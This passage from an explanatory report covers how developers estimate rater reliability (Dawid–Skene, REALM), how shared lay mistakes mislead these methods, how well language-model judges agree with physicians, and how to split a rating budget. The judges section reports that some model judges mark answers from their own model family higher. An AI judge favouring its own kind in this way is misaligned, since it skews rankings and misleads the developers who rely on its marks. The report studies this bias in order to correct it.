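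### Estimating reliability from the votes

Developers who have already collected the ratings can try to work out afterwards whom to trust. The classic method is an algorithm that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It needs several raters per item and works as follows:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and build an error table for each rater. For each true label, the table records how often the rater gave each possible label.
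3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is $t$ is proportional to:

$$\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is how common label $t$ is overall, $y_j$ is the label rater $j$ gave, and $C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$ is the entry in rater $j$'s error table for giving that label when the true label is $t$.

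Suppose two raters who are each right 60% of the time prefer answer A, and one who is right 90% of the time prefers answer B. The probability of these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036 if A is better and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability that B is better is therefore 80%, even though A won the vote.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the algorithm to preference data, with "tie" as a third label. They average the correct entries in each rater's table to get a reliability score, then give more training weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters split three to two, the pair's consistency score is 0.03, compared with 1 for a unanimous vote. The training weight calculated from this score never falls below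 0.5, so contested pairs still count at least half as much as unanimous ones.

Giving less weight to pairs on which raters disagree is sensible if disagreement is mostly noise. But a pair on which a pharmacologist disagrees with four lay raters may be the most informative one in the dataset, and this method can give it less weight than a pair on which all the raters made the same mistake.

A newer method can estimate reliability even when each item has only one label. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model and estimate its raters' expertise at the same time, from nothing but the labels and the raters' identities. They assume that a rater with expertise $\beta$ gives label $y$ with probability:

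$$\beta \, P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta}{K}$$

$P_{\text{model}}(y)$ is the model's probability for that label, and $K$ is the number of options. A rater with a $\beta$ of 1 labels as the model would, and one with a $\beta$ of 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and every rater's $\beta$ together, so labels from apparent guessers gradually lose influence.

On three sets of real crowdsourced labels, REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In the test on toxic comments, with a medium-sized model and every label available, accuracy was 73.1% with REALM, 69.9% with Dawid–Skene and 66.6% with majority voting. The researchers built the rater pools from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, so the raters differed more than they normally would. REALM made no real difference on a fourth dataset, where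 the trained raters were of similar quality.

Ghiasvand and colleagues also tested REALM on artificial raters whose accuracy they had set. With three raters, REALM ranked them correctly in every test. With five or ten, its ranking correlated with the true one at 0.82 to 1.00. On questions with three or more options, it estimated the expertise of raters who were right 90% of the time at 0.81 to 0.99. With only two options, as is usual in preference data, it estimated a 90% rater at 0.28 to 0.44. Guessing is right half the time when there are two options, so it is harder to distinguish from knowledge. A developer who read 0.28 as an accuracy would dismiss an excellent rater.

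In one version of the two-option test, two of the three raters were wrong 90% of the time, so most of the labels were false. The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training and 76% with REALM, close to the 78% it reached with true labels. This is probably because the questions were about everyday physics, and the model had already learned enough of it to identify the reliable rater. A model that had learned the same misunderstanding of a drug as its lay raters would not have this advantage.

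Modelling rater reliability can bring only small gains on real preference data. Shejole and colleagues estimate each rater's reliability together with the Bradley–Terry rewards. On 250,249 comparisons of photographs, their method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the ordinary model, which treats all raters alike. When they added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, their method stayed accurate while the ordinary model got much worse. The original workers had already passed the test with large age gaps, which may be why there was little to correct.

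### When raters share a mistake

Methods that estimate reliability from votes alone have the same weakness. Suppose two lay raters and a pharmacologist compare 100 pairs of answers. All three choose the better answer on 80 pairs. On the other 20, the worse answer is more polished, and both lay raters choose it while the pharmacologist does not.

The pharmacologist made no mistakes and the two lay raters made 20 each. But Dawid–Skene starts from the majority vote, which matches the lay raters' choice on all 100 pairs. Their error tables therefore show no mistakes, while the pharmacologist's shows only 80% accuracy. In the next round, the lay raters' votes outweigh the pharmacologist's wherever they disagree, so the estimates don't change.

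Hosseini and colleagues' method, which can give a rater a negative reliability, has the same problem. Reversing the sign of every reward and every rater's reliability fits the votes equally well, so the votes can't determine whether the negative reliability belongs to the lay raters or the pharmacologist.

In their 2026 experiments, the method chose between these accounts by following the majority of raters, which the researchers call "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee". With three reliable artificial raters and one reversed rater, who tended to choose the worse option, it learned the right rewards in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, it never learned them. The researchers also tried every possible mixture of ten reliable, random and reversed raters. The method was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and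 little better than chance when the numbers were equal.

Even the majority rule depended on the reward model's starting values. When these were large and random instead of zero, the model was right in only 36% of runs with three reliable raters and one who always reversed their choices. Raters who reversed their choices only some of the time got a trust value near zero or slightly above it. Lay raters who are misled only by polished answers are more like these occasional reversers than consistent ones, so the method would tend to ignore their choices rather than correct them.

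Developers can settle such disagreements with trusted labels, which might come from planted errors, confirmed diagnoses or a specialist's careful check of a sample. In the example, checking some of the 20 disputed pairs would show that the lay raters had been wrong. But even with correct reliability estimates, several lay raters may outweigh a specialist who disagrees with them. Suppose a trusted sample shows that three lay raters are each right 80% of the time and a specialist 95% of the time. If all three lay raters prefer A and the specialist prefers B, Dawid–Skene gives A a score of 0.8³ × 0.05 = 0.0256 and B a score of 0.2³ × 0.95 = 0.0076, which makes the probability that A is better 77%.

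The algorithm makes this mistake because it counts the three lay votes as independent evidence, even though the same confident sentence may have misled all three people. Separate error tables for different kinds of question would help, since lay raters could be excellent at judging clarity but nearly useless at judging doses. A version of REALM by Ghiasvand and colleagues estimates each rater's expertise separately for each task. The developer would still need some trusted labels for dose questions to discover that most raters get those questions wrong.

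### Language models as judges

Language models can score thousands of answers quickly, and on some tasks they agree with experts nearly as closely as experts agree with one another. For the Polish examination questions, Lasik and colleagues compared their experts with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also saw the official answers. The experts passed 220 of 743 answers and the model passed 270. The kappa between the experts and the model was 0.649, which is usually described as substantial agreement.

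The model's agreement with the experts looks less reassuring when the errors are counted. The two totals and the kappa imply that the model passed about 83 answers that the experts had failed, and failed about 33 that they had passed. Experts had therefore rejected about 31% of the answers that the model accepted.

A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. The model tended to check for overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the text. Some answers used medical terms that do not exist, including mixtures of Polish and English, and others used real terms in the wrong sense. Both human and model judges need medical knowledge and a command of medical vocabulary in the language they are judging.

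On the German flashcard questions, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, came even closer to physicians. Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the consensus of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.709. The model reached 0.694 against the consensus of all ten. Combining five models by majority vote raised kappa by only about 0.001.

Philipp and colleagues also found that four of the five models they tested gave their own answers higher marks than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, model judges gave higher marks to answers by another model from their own family. A bias of that size could easily reorder a close ranking, so developers should use a judge from a different family and check its marks against physicians' marks.

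Physicians declined to judge more often as the questions became harder, but seven of the nine model judges abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, including the two that agreed best with the physicians, which never abstained. A developer who wants to send only the difficult cases to a specialist can't rely on a judge that rarely abstains to pick them out.

Model judges may be most useful where the alternative is an untrained crowd. When Kumar and colleagues compared ratings of empathy, the median kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Against the experts' median rating, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60 and crowdworkers reached 0.33. The comparison with experts slightly favours the model, because the median of three experts is a steadier target than any one expert. The model was also weak at detecting whether a supporter had dismissed someone's emotions, with a kappa of 0.17 compared with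 the experts' median of 0.49. A developer looking for harmful replies would care more about that measure than most of the others.

A judge trained on human preferences may also inherit the raters' mistakes. The evidence is indirect, but in the MultiPref data all three language models agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts, and clinicians found that GPT-5 overrated warm answers that lacked safety advice. If the chatbot and its judge were both trained on lay raters' preference for polish, the judge's approval adds little evidence that an answer is good. The judge can still save expert time on errors that the developer has shown it can find.

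### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $2,000 to find dangerous errors in 1,000 medical answers, 100 of which contain one. Rating an answer takes about four minutes, as it did for Bologna and colleagues' physicians. A lay rater at $15 an hour costs $1 per answer, and a specialist at $100 an hour costs $6.67. The budget buys either 2,000 lay ratings or 300 specialist ratings.

All the rates in this example are invented. The specialist finds 80% of the errors, and lay raters wrongly flag 10% of the sound answers. The table shows what each plan would achieve if lay raters find 30% of the errors and if they find 60%.

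| How the developer spends $2,000 | Lay raters find 30% | Lay raters find 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Two lay ratings per answer, no specialist | 51 errors among 222 flagged answers | 84 errors among 255 flagged answers |
| Specialist rates 300 random answers | 24 errors confirmed | 24 errors confirmed |
| One lay rating per answer, then 150 specialist ratings, flagged answers first | 26 errors confirmed | 48 errors confirmed |

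Lay raters alone flag the most errors, but more than two-thirds of their flags are false alarms and no money is left to check them. In the mixed plan, a specialist reads the answers that lay raters flag. This works well if lay raters find 60% of the errors, because one lay rating per answer then flags 60 faulty answers and 90 sound ones, and the specialist has time to read exactly 150. If lay raters find only 30%, the mixed plan is barely better than giving the specialist randomly chosen answers, because half the budget has gone on ratings that miss most of the errors.

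The totals also don't show which kinds of error each plan finds. A specialist who reads random answers will meet every kind, while one who reads flagged answers will see mainly those that lay raters can recognise. If no lay rater notices wrong doses, the mixed plan will miss almost all of them and still look productive. Sending only disputed answers to an extra expert creates the same problem. Philipp and colleagues did this for 3,600 of their questions, calling on a tenth physician when the first two had not settled every answer. The extra ratings settled 92% of the open cases, but the tenth physician was not called on for any question where the first two had agreed on the wrong marks.

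Raters' pay matters as much as their skill. At the $25 an hour that Bologna and colleagues paid, $2,000 would buy 1,200 physician ratings. A physician could then read every answer once and find 80 of the 100 errors, so there would be little reason to hire lay raters for this job.

When specialists are expensive, the developer can pay them for work that others can reuse. Suppose the 1,000 answers are ten different models' replies to the same 100 questions. For $1,000, a specialist could spend six minutes on each question, listing the errors and omissions to look for. If these lists raised the lay raters' detection rate from 30% to 60%, the first batch would still end with 150 flagged answers and no money to check them. But the lists could be reused for the next ten models, and from then on the same $2,000 would confirm 48 errors instead of 26. The developer could plant errors among the answers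 to test whether the lists had helped, and have specialists rate a few unflagged answers to find what the lists had left out.
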